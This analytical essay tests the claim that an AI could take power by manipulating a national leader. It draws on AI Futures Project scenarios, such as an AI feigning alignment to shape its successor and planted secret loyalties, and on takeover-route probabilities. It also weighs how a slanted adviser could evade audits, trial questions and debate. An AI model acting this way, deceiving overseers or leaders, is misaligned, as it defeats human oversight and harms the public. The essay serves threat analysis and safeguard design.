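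The strongest objection to Harari's claim is that a system able to manipulate a head of government this well might not need her. If it understood her better than her own staff do, planned years ahead and hid from every monitor, it could presumably also hack, earn money and design weapons. The reply draws on Bengio and colleagues' point that until machines can run power stations and chip factories, an AI that kills or alienates the people who run them destroys itself. Those people take orders from leaders, so influence over a leader would still be useful. This limits Harari's claim to a middle range of ability, in which a system is very good at handling people but still needs them for physical work. If robots improve quickly, AI could pass through that range quickly.

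### What the stories add

The AI Futures Project's best-known scenario, *AI 2027*, follows the race to build more capable AI month by month. The project aimed for predictive accuracy, while accepting that this was one of many possible futures. A fictional American company, OpenBrain, builds an earlier version of the misaligned Agent-4 described above. This Agent-4 does not try to escape from its data centre. The project reasons that as long as Agent-4 appears aligned, people will trust it with more and more, including the design of its successor. Agent-4 plans to pass its own aims on to that successor.

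The AI Futures Project's scenario has two endings. In one, the race with China continues, and the AI waits until there are enough robots, then releases a bioweapon that kills everyone. In the other, outside researchers help OpenBrain build a system it can monitor. The resulting superintelligence obeys a committee of company leaders and officials, who gain power over everyone else.

In the first ending, the AI combines the two routes, relying on human trust while it needs human labour and using force once it doesn't. The first people whose trust it needs are a company's engineers and managers rather than rulers, because engineers and managers decide what the system may do and what replaces it.

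In a second story, the AI Futures Project's *How an AI company CEO could quietly take over the world*, the plotter is a human instead of an AI. It begins in July 2027, when OpenBrain's head fears that the government will push him aside. He has private access to a version of the company's AI that never refuses a request and keeps no logs. Using a hunt for spies as a pretext, he gets a few submissive employees to grant him extra permissions, and he switches off some of the monitoring. His AI then trains the next model to be secretly loyal to him, and that model does the same to its successor, Agent-5.

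Agent-5 gradually extends its influence to the presidency. It writes the company head's speeches and advises him on his appearance. It also helps other ambitious people, but gives his rivals slightly worse help at important moments. It runs or writes the code for most social media sites, and makes flattering stories about him a little more prominent there. In 2028 a politician close to him wins the presidency and appoints him special adviser. The company head then replaces the president's other advisers one at a time, until he resembles a Japanese shogun, the military governor who held power while the emperor reigned. The president keeps formal authority, but foreign diplomats settle matters with the company head before the ceremony.

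This is close to the outcome that Harari fears, and the AI Futures Project lists the assumptions behind it. The developers must succeed in giving their AI the aims they intend, yet nobody can reliably check what aims it has. One company must be well ahead of all the others, and its head must want power and take the chance. The authors think the first assumption may very well be false. Team members guess that, if AI itself doesn't take over first, there is a 2 to 20 percent chance that some company head uses AI to become dictator. That range covers every way this could happen, including this scenario.

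One reader of the story doubted that small acts of sabotage and slightly slanted news feeds could achieve so much. The reader guessed, without much confidence, that they would multiply the company head's odds of becoming dictator by ten at most, for example from one in a thousand to about one in a hundred. The reader argued that TikTok has had similar power over what people see but was never in a position to put a strongly pro-Chinese candidate in office, and that the people losing power would notice something was wrong.

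The story's author answered that a man who runs the leading AI company already has power and prestige, so his odds are better than a stranger's. Multiplying the odds by ten would indeed raise a 10 percent chance to 53 percent. But the sceptic replied that if the man has a 10 percent chance without any secret loyalty, the secret loyalty is a distraction from the main problem. The sceptic partly conceded only after learning how capable Agent-5 is meant to be, and then thought that an AI vastly better at politics than any human would more likely than not succeed at this sort of manipulation.

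By the end they mostly agreed about what would follow from such an ability but disagreed about whether a system would have it. The story isn't evidence on that question, because its writers chose how good Agent-5 is at politics. Another reader noted that there is plenty of research on nudging large groups of people, but very little to suggest that an AI can get a particular person to do a particular thing, except perhaps by blackmail. A third thought that great skill might be unnecessary inside a company, where many important decisions are close. If managers base those decisions on experiments that the AI runs, it can tip the decisions by slanting the experiments.

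The writers' reasons for choosing one route over the other are more useful than their endings. An earlier draft of the story about the company head ended in a military coup. The author dropped that ending because a system able to defeat the American armed forces with robots could probably find a less heavy-handed way to take power. In *What happens when superhuman AIs compete for control*, Agent-4 treats copying itself out of OpenBrain's computers as a last resort, since it would then have little computing power, no strong allies and no alibi if caught. It instead lets Chinese hackers steal it, and finds an ally in the Chinese company's AI.

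Both reasons favour working through other people or institutions, but they also give a writer reason to prefer a slow plot to a sudden one. The three stories aren't independent opinions, because they come from the same project, share characters and a timetable, and assume that AI progress speeds up sharply once AI does the research. They are good evidence that the quiet route is a coherent plan, but little evidence of how often it would work. None of them follows the attempts that fail, for example because an aide checks the figures and the ruler changes supplier.

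### Who would be using whom?

An AI system might not have to corrupt a leader who came to it with his own plan to seize power. Readers of Forethought's report on AI-enabled coups debated whether a human power grab makes a takeover by misaligned AI more or less likely.

One of them suggested that a human dictator might be the lesser evil. If a coup ended the race between companies, it would remove much of the pressure that makes misaligned AI likely. Another agreed that the remaining risk would probably be lower afterwards, partly because the AI systems would have seized a country on someone's orders and handed it to him, which suggests that they do what people ask.

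The same person thought the danger lay in the attempt itself, because most people would oppose the plot. The plotter therefore couldn't easily use people to check his AI systems, and would have to trust those systems when a hidden aim would do the most harm. A third participant wasn't reassured by the handover either, because a misaligned AI that used a human to take over the country might keep him while he was still useful, for instance in dealing with other governments, and get rid of him later.

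The third participant's argument is better. Suppose an observer thinks a plotter's AI is as likely to be loyal as to be biding its time, and that an AI biding its time would hand over power nine times in ten. If the AI does hand over power, the observer's confidence in its loyalty should rise only from 50 to 53 percent. The participants were left unsure what to call a case in which a man believes he is in charge but the AI is bound to end up in control. The AI Futures Project makes the same point about its own story. From the outside, a company head seizing power with a loyal AI looks basically identical to an AI exploiting a company head and later turning on him, so he would need unreasonable confidence in its loyalty.

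A plotter of this kind is much easier to capture than an ordinary ruler. He has switched off the monitors himself, told hardly anyone, and made the system his only source of advice on his most dangerous decision. Sejanus had to keep visitors away from Tiberius, but a plotter isolates himself to keep his plans secret. Harari's comparison with Tiberius therefore fits an ambitious leader, in a democracy or a dictatorship, at least as well as a frightened one.

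### Which step decides it

The table breaks each route into steps to show where the routes differ. All the percentages are invented, and each is the chance of completing a step if the steps above it have succeeded. The 39 percent comes from the example of the ten orders.

| Through a leader | Chance | Directly | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| The system keeps a hidden aim through training and testing | 50% | The system keeps a hidden aim through training and testing | 50% |
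| The ruler relies on it for security and appointments | 80% | It copies itself beyond its developers' control | 40% |
| She signs all ten orders before anyone notices | 39% | It takes over the networks it needs | 30% |
| Its control outlasts her | 30% | It withstands the state's response | 20% |
| **All four steps** | **4.7%** | **All four steps** | **1.2%** |

With these numbers, the route through a leader is about four times as likely to succeed. The first step is the same for both routes, so it cancels out. Evidence that AI systems have hidden aims matters a great deal to whether to worry, but it can't show which route is easier.

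The ranking is fragile. If the monthly chance of discovery in the example rises from 1 percent to 3, the figure for the ten orders drops from 39 percent to 7, and the whole route drops to 0.8 percent, below the direct one. A small difference in how closely people watch the ruler's adviser can therefore reverse the ranking. If robots and weapons improved enough for the system to withstand the state's response 80 percent of the time, the direct route would rise to 4.8 percent, and manipulating the leader would no longer have an advantage.

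For systems that still need human labour, then, the comparison depends on the third step, where the ruler signs the orders. The system's chance of success there depends on how many attempts succeed for each one that somebody recognises, not on persuasiveness alone. If the monthly chances of success and detection in the example were halved, to 5 percent and 0.5 percent, the system would still get each order signed 91 percent of the time, but it would take twice as long. A weak persuader can therefore do as well as a strong one if people seldom notice its attempts and the ruler stays in office long enough. Experiments have measured how far AI moves people's views, but there is little experimental evidence on how often a ruler's staff would notice the manipulation.

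Expert opinion doesn't settle the question. For a September 2026 paper, Levy and colleagues at the research organisation FAR.AI asked eight experts to rank the risk of five scenarios in which an AI persuades someone at an AI company to weaken control over the AI. Nearly every scenario received every rank from most to least risky. The experts disagreed mainly about how well persuasion would work, and the doubters pointed to monitors and to the difficulty of coordinating many copies of the AI over a long time.

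Harari's argument passes over the last step in taking power through a leader, in which control no longer depends on her. Sejanus never got that far. His power came from the emperor's trust, and it ended within a day of the emperor withdrawing it. To keep its position, an AI system would need an order that the ruler couldn't take back, such as one giving it command of armed drones or of the only system that pays the army. The company head in the story could have used the weaknesses that Agent-5 had hidden in the Pentagon's autonomous weapons, though he never needed to. Once an AI system controls weapons of that kind, it can do without the ruler, and the manipulation has led to a direct takeover that she authorized.

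## Comparing regimes: do a free press and an opposition protect democratic leaders?

An AI system that gets a ruler to sign orders has not yet taken control if a court strikes some down and the legislature refuses to fund others. Harari argues that such obstacles make democracies harder for an AI to take over than dictatorships. His examples in an interview with Spotmedia include Congress, the courts, the press, state governors, big companies and campaigning groups.

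Harari's argument starts with a president whom the AI already manipulates, so it concerns what happens after she signs a decree. Whether democratic leaders are harder to mislead in the first place is a separate question, which depends on whether a free press and an opposition keep them better informed. Judges could overturn half the decrees of a president who believes everything her AI adviser tells her, while a president who reads honest newspapers could have judges who do whatever she asks.

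Blocking helps more when it can reach more steps of a takeover. In the invented example of the ten orders, the system had a 39 percent chance of getting them all signed before anyone noticed. If a court or legislature then had a one-in-five chance of blocking each order, the system's chance of getting all ten into force would fall to 4 percent. But courts seldom review which software a ministry buys or which adviser a president sacks. If they could review only three of the ten orders, the chance would be 20 percent.

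### Famines and the free press

The best-known evidence that a free press informs rulers comes from famines. In *Development as Freedom* (1999), the economist Amartya Sen wrote that no famine has ever taken place in a functioning democracy. He argued that this is because a government that faces elections and criticism has a strong motive to prevent famine, and because a free press brings it news of droughts and floods that its own officials might hide.

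Sen mainly compares India, which since independence has had no famine on the scale of Bengal's in 1943, with China, where tens of millions of people died during the Great Leap Forward. At the height of the Chinese famine, he notes, the authorities believed they had 100 million tonnes more grain than they did, and no newspaper was free to correct them. In 1962 Mao told party officials that without democracy the leaders could not know what was happening below them.

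Critics have offered several counterexamples to Amartya Sen's claim that famines do not occur in functioning democracies. In 2002, hundreds and perhaps thousands of people starved in Malawi under an elected government. The government had sold its grain reserve, partly because official estimates overstated the harvest of cassava and sweet potatoes. In Niger in 2005, foreign television crews filmed starving children, and the elected president, Mamadou Tandja, told the BBC that his people looked well fed. Defenders of Sen can reply that far fewer people died in these cases than in China, or that neither country was a fully functioning democracy. The second reply risks making the claim true by definition, if a country stops counting as a democracy whenever it has a famine.

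Tandja had the information and rejected it, which suggests that a ruler's motive to act matters at least as much as being informed. Timothy Besley and Robin Burgess (2002), in *The Political Economy of Government Responsiveness*, found that Indian state governments did more to distribute food after bad harvests where newspapers had more readers. Their main explanation is that voters learn from newspapers which politicians helped and can reward them. If they are right, the press could prevent famines even if rulers learned nothing new from it.

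Famine is also unusually easy for outsiders to see. A reporter can drive to a village and photograph the people there, but can't check a satellite picture of a missile base or read a cable that an AI system ranked far down its list.

The 2003 Iraq war shows how little a free press may help when information is secret. President George W. Bush said that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons, but American forces found no stockpiles after the invasion. A commission that Bush appointed, led by Laurence Silberman and Charles Robb, reported in 2005 that the intelligence agencies had been wrong in almost all their prewar judgements about these weapons. It criticised the president's daily briefing, whose alarming headlines and repetition made very few sources look like many confirming reports. One source, an Iraqi engineer code-named Curveball, admitted in 2011 that he had made up his story about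 mobile weapons laboratories because he wanted Saddam Hussein overthrown.

The United States had an opposition party and thousands of newspapers throughout the lead-up to the invasion of Iraq. Most of the big papers repeated the government's claims, often after talking to the same officials and Iraqi exiles who had supplied the government. Reporters at one newspaper group, Knight Ridder, published serious doubts, but the invasion went ahead. The case shows that a press with good legal protection can depend on the same sources as the president. It isn't proof that Bush was captured, because he may have wanted the war whatever the briefings contained.

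### Growth figures and satellite pictures

Satellite measurements of light at night allow a broader comparison of regimes. Countries generally get brighter as their economies grow, and a government can falsify its growth figures much more easily than its brightness. *How Much Should We Trust the Dictator's GDP Growth Estimates?* (Luis Martínez, 2022) compares reported growth with changes in brightness across 184 countries from 1992 to 2013. For the same increase in light, more authoritarian governments reported more growth. Martínez estimates that autocracies overstate their annual growth by about 35 percent, so if a democracy reports growth of 2 percent, an autocracy that brightened by the same amount would report about 2.7 percent.

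This is good evidence that autocracies publish less accurate figures, but their rulers may know that the figures are false. Martínez also found that the exaggeration appears only in countries too rich to qualify for cheap loans from the World Bank's fund for poor countries. Governments that want those loans have a reason not to look richer. If officials exaggerate only when it benefits the government, somebody in the government probably knows roughly the true figure.

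Rulers can also find their own measures. According to a leaked American diplomatic cable, Li Keqiang, later China's premier, said in 2007 that his province's growth figures were "man-made". He watched electricity use, rail freight and bank lending instead. The grain figures of the Great Leap Forward misled the leadership because local officials lied to their superiors. But false growth figures may come from the top and be meant for foreigners and the public. To find out whether autocrats are worse informed than elected leaders, researchers would need to see the figures each ruler receives in private, and these seldom become public.

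### How fast the checks worked after Trump consulted Grok

No AI is known to have captured a president, so nobody can observe whether American institutions would stop one from doing so. But Trump's conversation with Grok about Venezuela shows how long those institutions took to find out that a president had consulted a chatbot before using force.

| Date | Event | Days from the raid |
|---|---|---|
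| December 2025 | Trump asks Grok how Venezuelans would react if the United States captured Maduro | 3 to 33 before |
| 3 January 2026 | US forces seize Maduro | 0 |
| 1 October 2026 | Time reports the conversation | 271 after |
| 29 October 2026 | Two senior House Democrats publish a demand for the records | 299 after |
| 3 November 2026 | Democrats win control of Congress | 304 after |
| 11 November 2026 | Date by which the two had asked for a briefing | 312 after |
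| About 3 January 2027 | The new Congress meets, and Democrats can issue subpoenas | 365 after |

*What Trump Has Built* (Cortellessa, 2026) made the conversation public. Four weeks later Jamie Raskin and Robert Garcia, the senior Democrats on the House Judiciary and Oversight committees, told Trump to preserve every prompt that he or his staff had given a chatbot in the course of official duties, along with the answers. They wanted a briefing by 5 p.m. on 11 November (Cortellessa, 2026, *House Democrats Demand Trump Preserve Grok AI Chats After TIME Report*). It was to be held behind closed doors and cover how the White House preserves, secures and monitors its chatbot records (House Oversight Committee Democrats, 2026, *Ranking Members Robert Garcia and Jamie Raskin Demand White House Preserve Trump’s*). They also asked about rules on typing in classified information and whether outside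 companies could see the conversations, according to the Korea Times.

Raskin and Garcia were in the minority party, which can request records but can't compel anyone to hand them over. A White House official answered through the press that the administration keeps all the records the law requires. News coverage up to early December doesn't appear to mention any briefing.

The official's answer depends on what the law requires, which the administration had been disputing for months. The Presidential Records Act of 1978 makes a president's official records public property. On 1 April 2026, Axios' *Trump's DOJ says he's not required to turn over official records* (2026) reported that the Justice Department had concluded that the law was unconstitutional. According to Axios' *Inside Trump's assault on public records* (2026), a White House spokesperson insisted that Trump was committed to preserving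 his records and that staff could not delete emails or documents from its system.

A press-freedom group and others sued. In *Freedom of the Press Foundation v. Trump* (2026), Judge John Bates ordered the White House Office, the vice president's office and Trump's chief of staff to comply with the Act in full from 26 May. KRDO reports that he declined to directly restrict the president or vice president. Appeal judges heard the government's challenge in October. *Appeals court questions Trump push to own presidential records* (Hallas, 2026) describes them pressing the government's lawyers hard. They do not seem to have ruled since.

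A White House aide who deleted a chatbot transcript would therefore be defying a court, but the order does not bind Trump himself. If the December session ran on Musk's account, his company might have the only full copy. The rules are firmer for agency staff. National Archives guidance treats prompts that they save and use for official purposes as likely federal records, but if nobody saved a prompt, there is no record to preserve.

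Several of the institutions on Harari's list did their jobs. A journalist published what an official had seen, a campaigning group defended the records law in court, and members of Congress asked sensible questions. All of this happened too late to affect the raid, because members of Congress did not know beforehand that there was anything to ask about.

Someone inside the government realized in time that the Chinese ship's cargo had been misidentified, and the press reported the story months later. Nobody stopped an American strike on an Iranian elementary school that killed at least 123 children. House Judiciary Committee Democrats cite a Bloomberg investigation that found military reliance on AI was partly to blame. Neither case is known to have involved Grok.

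### When a late check is still useful

The Grok story took nine months to come out, but a delay like that matters less if a takeover needs many steps. In the example of the ten orders, each order took about nine months on average. The press would report the first order while the system was still working on the second or third, and the ruler's opponents would have years to undo it. A judge can restore the auditors, and a new president can bring back the security chief who distrusted the system, although nobody can undo a missile launch.

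Harari's claim is therefore much stronger for a gradual takeover than for one disastrous decision. The exception is an order the ruler can't take back, such as the one about armed drones. If the system got that order signed early, the next nine months would be enough.

Elections are the strongest of the later checks, and the November vote changed the position of the two Democrats who had written to Trump. Garcia should become chair of the Oversight Committee, and his party will be able to subpoena records and make officials testify, according to OPB's *Back in the majority, Democrats have plans for a long list of* (2026). He advised the administration to "LAWYER UP." The chatbot records will compete for attention with the Epstein files, the Iran war and the Trump family's businesses. Voters also had other reasons for electing this Congress, and OPB lists public corruption and failing leadership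 among the issues that concerned them most. But the opposition's subpoena power is useful whatever voters' reasons were.

Investigators can subpoena only records that still exist. The Daily Beast reports that the Washington Post asked Trump's presidential library for the private messages he sent on Twitter during his first term, and the library replied that it couldn't find any. The public has to wait five years after a president leaves office to make such a request, which means 2034 for Trump's second term.

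### What weakens the protection

Speed and secrecy weaken democratic checks most in the decisions that are hardest to reverse. A president who must decide on a strike by morning will not see the options discussed in the press first. Information about an operation sometimes leaks beforehand, but not always to people who would question it. In April 2026, for example, prosecutors charged an American soldier with using classified information to bet on Maduro's removal.

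Journalists and opposition politicians may also use the same few AI systems as the president. Suppose a slanted claim reaches a president's staff, an opposition party and a newspaper, and each has an even chance of spotting the slant. If they check it independently, there is an 88 percent chance that at least one will spot it. If all three ask the system that produced it, or another with the same slant, they will tend to be fooled together, and the chance falls towards 50 percent. A shared system doesn't always produce agreement. President Lee and the lawmaker who challenged him got different answers from Gemini, though both were still relying on Google.

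Harari also worries about the public's information. He told Spotmedia that Facebook's own researchers estimated that its algorithm had automatically played 53 percent of the videos people watched in Myanmar around the time of the violence against the Rohingya minority in 2016 and 2017. He thinks democracy collapses if bots and algorithms make up most of the voices in a public debate, and he wants governments to ban bots that pretend to be people. This limits his claim that democracies are safer, since the press and the voters can restrain a captured president only if they don't depend on algorithms for their own picture of events.

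An opposition can attack so many decisions that a leader learns little from its attacks. Suppose one in five of a president's decisions is a mistake, and the opposition attacks 95 percent of the mistakes and 90 percent of everything else. Its attack on a particular decision should raise her estimate of the chance that it is a mistake from 20 percent to 21 percent. If a cabinet colleague objects to half the mistakes and only 5 percent of her other decisions, the objection should raise it to 71 percent. When Raskin and Garcia called Grok a "Hitler-friendly chatbot" in their letter, the phrase was unlikely to make Trump doubt Grok's forecast about Venezuela, though it may have made other people want to see the transcript.

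An AI system may stay in use after an election removes the leader it advised. Career civil servants also stay when governments change, but in Britain, by convention, they don't show incoming ministers the advice they gave to a government of another party. If an AI system worked for both governments and kept its memory, it would hold more information about the last prime minister's decisions than the new one has, and she would have no easy way to find out whether it had slanted them. She could replace the system if someone gave her a reason to.

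Rival advisers are the best answer to several of these problems. An American president does not choose the researchers and auditors who work for Congress, or the advisers to the fifty state governors. They can use different AI systems or none, and she cannot dismiss them for disagreeing. They can help her only where they have the facts, so they are more useful on budgets and harvests than on whether a neighbouring country is about to attack.

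### Protections that dictators have

Harari's single paranoid individual has some protection against an adviser who wants to steer him, because he is suspicious. But suspicion can also lead a dictator to dismiss accurate warnings. On 17 June 1941 Stalin received a report from a source in the German air force that an attack could come at any moment. He scrawled an obscene dismissal on it, and Germany invaded five days later.

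Many dictators also set up rival agencies that spy on one another, which gives one security service good reason to denounce an AI system that another uses to mislead the ruler. Krishna and Morgan's opposed advisers protect a ruler in the same way. The protection fails when all the agencies are biased in the same direction, and fear of the ruler tends to push them all towards good news. Saddam Hussein had several services watching each other and the army. The *Iraqi Perspectives Report* (Woods et al., 2006), which drew on interviews with captured Iraqi officials, found that they had routinely lied to him about how ready his forces were. In the 2003 war, Saddam and the elected American president both had false pictures of Iraq's weapons and forces, though a public commission corrected the American one within two years.

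A dictator can try to get the information a free press would provide without allowing one. China's state news agency, Xinhua, sends the leadership confidential reports. Its reporters can investigate local officials' failures, and the central government has good reason to want them to. But they work for the party and have careers to lose, so it is safer for them to report corruption in a county than a mistake by the leaders themselves.

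Some dictatorships also have people at the top who can overrule the ruler. In October 1964 Khrushchev's colleagues in the Soviet leadership voted him out. An AI that had manipulated only Khrushchev would have lost its influence that day. Harari's claim that manipulating one person is enough fits a personal dictatorship, such as Saddam's, better than a party that can remove its leader. It also fits the decision to launch a strike in a democracy where one person can make that decision alone.

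A single national AI system would undermine both kinds of protection in a dictatorship. If the party, the army and the police all had to use the same approved model, an agency that wanted to expose a rival's slanted advice would get the same slant when it checked. The ruler's colleagues would also get the same slanted advice when they met to decide whether to remove him. Dictators may still find such a system attractive, because officials who can choose their own AI advisers are harder to control.

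## Safeguards: how a ruler can check an AI adviser

A ruler whose ministries all use one AI system cannot easily tell if it is slanted. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) describes control as a loop in which someone senses what is happening, decides, acts, and then senses the result. A ruler captured by her adviser still decides and acts, but she learns what is happening, and what her actions did, through the adviser. Most safeguards either give her information that the system did not select or test the system itself.

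In the missile case, the system could influence the president at six steps, and different safeguards apply to each.

| Step | What could go wrong | What could catch it |
|---|---|---|
| Ranking reports | The attaché's cable comes 212th | A separate ranking; planted test reports |
| Summarising | Doubts about a source disappear | Staff who read the originals |
| Estimating the risk | 60 percent instead of 40 | A rival adviser; estimates that analysts write first |
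| Listing options | Nobody mentions phoning the neighbour | An adviser with orders to object |
| Signing | The strike order is already drafted | A person with the means and time to refuse |
| Reporting afterwards | The system judges its own advice | Logs; another agency's report |

### Advisers who argue against each other

Krishna and Morgan proved that a ruler can gain from hearing two advisers with opposite biases, and experiments with AI advisers give this some support. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025), 68 people judged whether claims about COVID-19 were true. In some sessions they heard one AI adviser, which argued for the right answer about half the time, and in others they heard two AIs arguing opposite sides. Their accuracy rose from 63 to 70 percent with two advisers and fell from 61 to 60 percent with one.

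The single adviser had a small effect on average, but it influenced people strongly. Of the participants who started with the wrong answer, 75 percent switched when the adviser argued for the right one, but only 49 percent of those who started with the right answer kept it when the adviser argued for the wrong one. Participants could therefore tell a good case from a bad one to some extent, but a bad adviser still misled about half of those who had been right.

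*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar pattern with a newer model and obscure scientific subjects. People chose between a true and a false statement, and the researchers arranged for about half of them to start with a false belief. Reading a debate raised their accuracy from 41 to 58 percent, while a lone adviser made no significant difference. Each debater had three turns of up to 100 words, so a president would have time to read the whole exchange. She should read it herself, because debate helped AI judges less reliably. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 85 to 90 percent, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85 to 79, though that drop may be due to chance.

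Both experiments set one true answer against one false one. In a real debate, the two sides might argue over whether to strike or absorb the first salvo, and neither might mention a third option, such as a phone call. Both experiments also used two copies of the same model. If that model secretly favoured a strike, the copy told to oppose one could deliberately argue badly, and neither experiment tested for this. A debate also can't recover a cable that neither side has seen.

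Adding more AI advisers soon stops helping. In *More Isn't Always Better* (Tsuchiya and Baba, 2026), 348 people received advice from one, three or five simulated AI advisers, each right 70 percent of the time. Three advisers improved decisions more than one did on two of the three tasks, but five brought no further gain.

Agreement among the advisers made people more likely to give up correct answers. In a task where participants guessed people's incomes, those who were right kept their answer 21 percent of the time when all three advisers were wrong, and 60 percent of the time when one adviser sided with them. But a dissenter also made people less willing to accept a correct majority. When participants were wrong, they switched to the panel's correct majority answer 90 percent of the time if the panel was unanimous and 46 percent if it was split.

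### Do different systems make different mistakes?

If three AI systems give a ruler matching reports, their agreement is reassuring only if the systems tend to make different mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared hundreds of models on multiple-choice questions. On one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they picked the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, compared with the 33 percent expected if they had picked wrong answers at random. More accurate models had more errors in common, even when they came from different companies.

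*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) tested GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on forecasting, which is closer to intelligence work. The models gave probabilities for 568 yes-or-no questions whose outcomes were already known. The correlation between their errors averaged 0.77, where 1 would mean the errors rose and fell exactly together. Among human forecasters it is usually between 0.1 and 0.3. Averaging three equally good forecasts reduces the typical error by only about 8 percent if their errors correlate at 0.77, compared with about 32 percent at 0.2.

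All three models also overestimated how likely events were. The models are old, but if their successors do the same, a president who asks three companies' systems whether a neighbouring country will attack will get three estimates that are too high.

AI systems from different countries can still make the same mistakes. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, tested 67 models from 21 developers, including leading American and Chinese ones, on 330 mathematics problems. All 67 failed on the same 17 problems, more than twice as many as the overlap between pairs of models would predict. A majority vote can also be less accurate than the best single model. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right 84 percent of the time and the best single model 90.5 percent, although on 98 percent of the questions at least one of the 15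 was right. A ruler would learn more by finding out why one system disagrees than by counting votes, but with 15 systems at least one will disagree on nearly every question.

*Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) similarly reports that using a checker from another company's model family did not reduce shared errors, although it had been expected to. Pairing a model that was reluctant to give verdicts with a decisive one did help. A government should therefore choose its second adviser by testing both systems on past cases and seeing where each went wrong, rather than by relying on the company's name.

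These findings concern errors, not hidden aims, and systems from rival companies are much less likely to share a secret loyalty than a mistake. If an American firm had built a secret loyalty into its system, a Chinese competitor's system would probably not have it, and a disagreement between the two could reveal it.

This is the best argument for trying models from different countries, as Bryson does. She was describing her own academic work, in which she also puts hard problems to people from different fields, and was not advising presidents. The practice would protect a president better against one owner's aims than against errors. The president would also have to keep secrets out of the foreign systems, or run downloadable models on her government's own computers.

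Rulers can choose from many AI suppliers, but few are among the best. According to the OECD's *Artificial Intelligence markets*, the number of developers of language models for reasoning, coding and similar work rose from 9 in January 2024 to 47 in April 2026. Only eight of the 47 had a model that was the best available at its price, and the overwhelming majority of leading models came from the United States or China. A prime minister elsewhere who wants two strong advisers from different countries will therefore probably buy both from foreign powers. But developers usually stay among the best for only a few months, so a government with short contracts can switch suppliers.

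### People who can still do the work

A ruler can also check an AI adviser against human forecasters. In Spiro's data, the combined forecast of people on a prediction site had about half the error score of the best of the three models. Newer models may have closed that gap, but human forecasts could still help if people make different mistakes from the models.

That benefit disappears if the people see the AI's answer first and shift their own answers towards it. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) found that combining independent human and AI judgements is more accurate than showing people the AI's advice. In the missile case, three analysts could each write down the chance of an attack before anyone opened the AI's estimate. If they wrote 35, 40 and 45 percent and the AI's estimate was 60, the president would have a reason to ask about the difference, which she would not have if she saw only the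 AI's figure.

Rulers can also appoint someone to object to the AI's advice. Hill (2026), in *Executive Judgement in AI-Mediated Decision-Making Environments*, warns that telling a model to argue the opposite case isn't enough, because its objections may rest on the same sources and assumptions as the original advice. A person with other sources, such as a diplomat who has just spoken to a neighbouring country's ambassador, can do more. Rosenbacke and colleagues add that the objection has to come before the decision, from someone whose pay and promotion don't depend on the answer. They compare this to the cord on a Toyota production line, which any worker can pull to stop production without fear of punishment. Many rulers would find that protection hard to grant, and the dictator's information problem exists because some rulers never grant it.

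These arrangements need people who can do the analysis unaided, and AI may erode that ability. Vicente (2025) notes that some observers expect experts who use AI to lose skills and trainees to fail to acquire them, but that researchers have studied the long-term effects relatively little. Turnover would erode the ability even if nobody forgot anything. If an intelligence service replaces 7 percent of its analysts a year and new recruits always work with AI, about half of its analysts after ten years will never have sorted a night's cables without it.

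In 2013 the US Federal Aviation Administration encouraged airlines to have pilots fly by hand more often, because relying on autopilots can weaken their flying skills. A government could likewise give a tenth of its questions to teams that work without AI. This would be slower, but it would preserve the skill of answering questions without it and produce independent answers to compare with the system's.

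### Audits, trial questions and planted reports

A government can also examine the system directly. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 models, each to have one of 14 hidden behaviours and to deny it when asked. The behaviours included flattery, opposition to AI regulation and secret loyalty to a country. An AI investigator then questioned each model and made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. At least one guess was right in 35.5 percent of attempts when the investigator used ordinary conversation, and in 58 percent when it used the best tool, which generated many varied prompts automatically.

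The investigator reliably found behaviours that appear in everyday answers, such as flattery. Success also depended on how the developers had planted the behaviour. The best tool found more than 80 percent of behaviours planted through documents describing them, but did much worse on models trained with examples of the behaviour. Tools that examined a model's internal workings did worse overall than the best questioning methods.

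Allowing auditors ten guesses is also generous, because a president who receives ten suspicions about her adviser, at most one of them correct, still has to decide which to believe. Auditors would also produce ten suspicions about an honest system. Lamerton and Roger found that the loyalty they planted survived when they mixed its training examples with a much larger number of harmless ones, which also made those examples harder to spot.

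A ruler can usually expose a steady slant by asking an AI adviser trial questions whose answers she already knows. If a system slanted one answer in every hundred, whatever the subject, it would have less than a 1 percent chance of answering 500 trial questions without slanting any. But suppose it slants its advice only when the answer could start a war or end its own contract, and none of the 500 questions has such stakes. It will pass them all, as an honest system would, so she can't tell from the result which kind she has. The test may do harm, because after 500 good answers she will probably give the system more to do.

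An adviser that plans ahead would also save its lies for when they would help it most, because the ruler might stop trusting it after one exposed lie. Juan Pujol, a double agent whom the British called Garbo, did this to Germany in 1944. He had spent years sending his German handlers reports that included true information. He even warned them of the Normandy landings, deliberately too late for the warning to help. Three days after the landings, he told them that Normandy was a diversion and the main attack would come near Calais. The Germans kept strong forces near Calais for weeks and awarded him the Iron Cross.

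Better tests look like ordinary work. Airport security systems insert pictures of fake weapons into the X-ray images that screeners check, and a government could do something similar with its incoming cables. Staff would write a realistic report, slip it in among the four thousand and see whether the system ranked it in the top thirty. If the system buried one relevant report in five, 20 planted reports would almost certainly reveal it. But if it buried only reports that argued against a strike, the staff would have to plant reports of that kind to catch it. They would also have to keep the false reports away from the president, or the test would mislead her.

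### What logs allow

Logs are most useful after the decision. The next morning, an investigator can find that the system ranked the attaché's cable 212th, give the same four thousand items to another system, and reword the president's question to see whether the answer changes. Staff can also sample the items the ranking left out. If one in a hundred of those mattered, an aide who read 20 a day would find an important one about every five days.

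These checks need more than the text of the conversation. To repeat a question fairly, the investigator needs the same version of the model with the same instructions. Vendors retire old versions, so a government should require its vendor to keep every version that has advised on an important decision. It should also record what people in the room said and did during the session. The log of Trump's session with Grok, for example, would not show what Musk said while the answer was on the screen.

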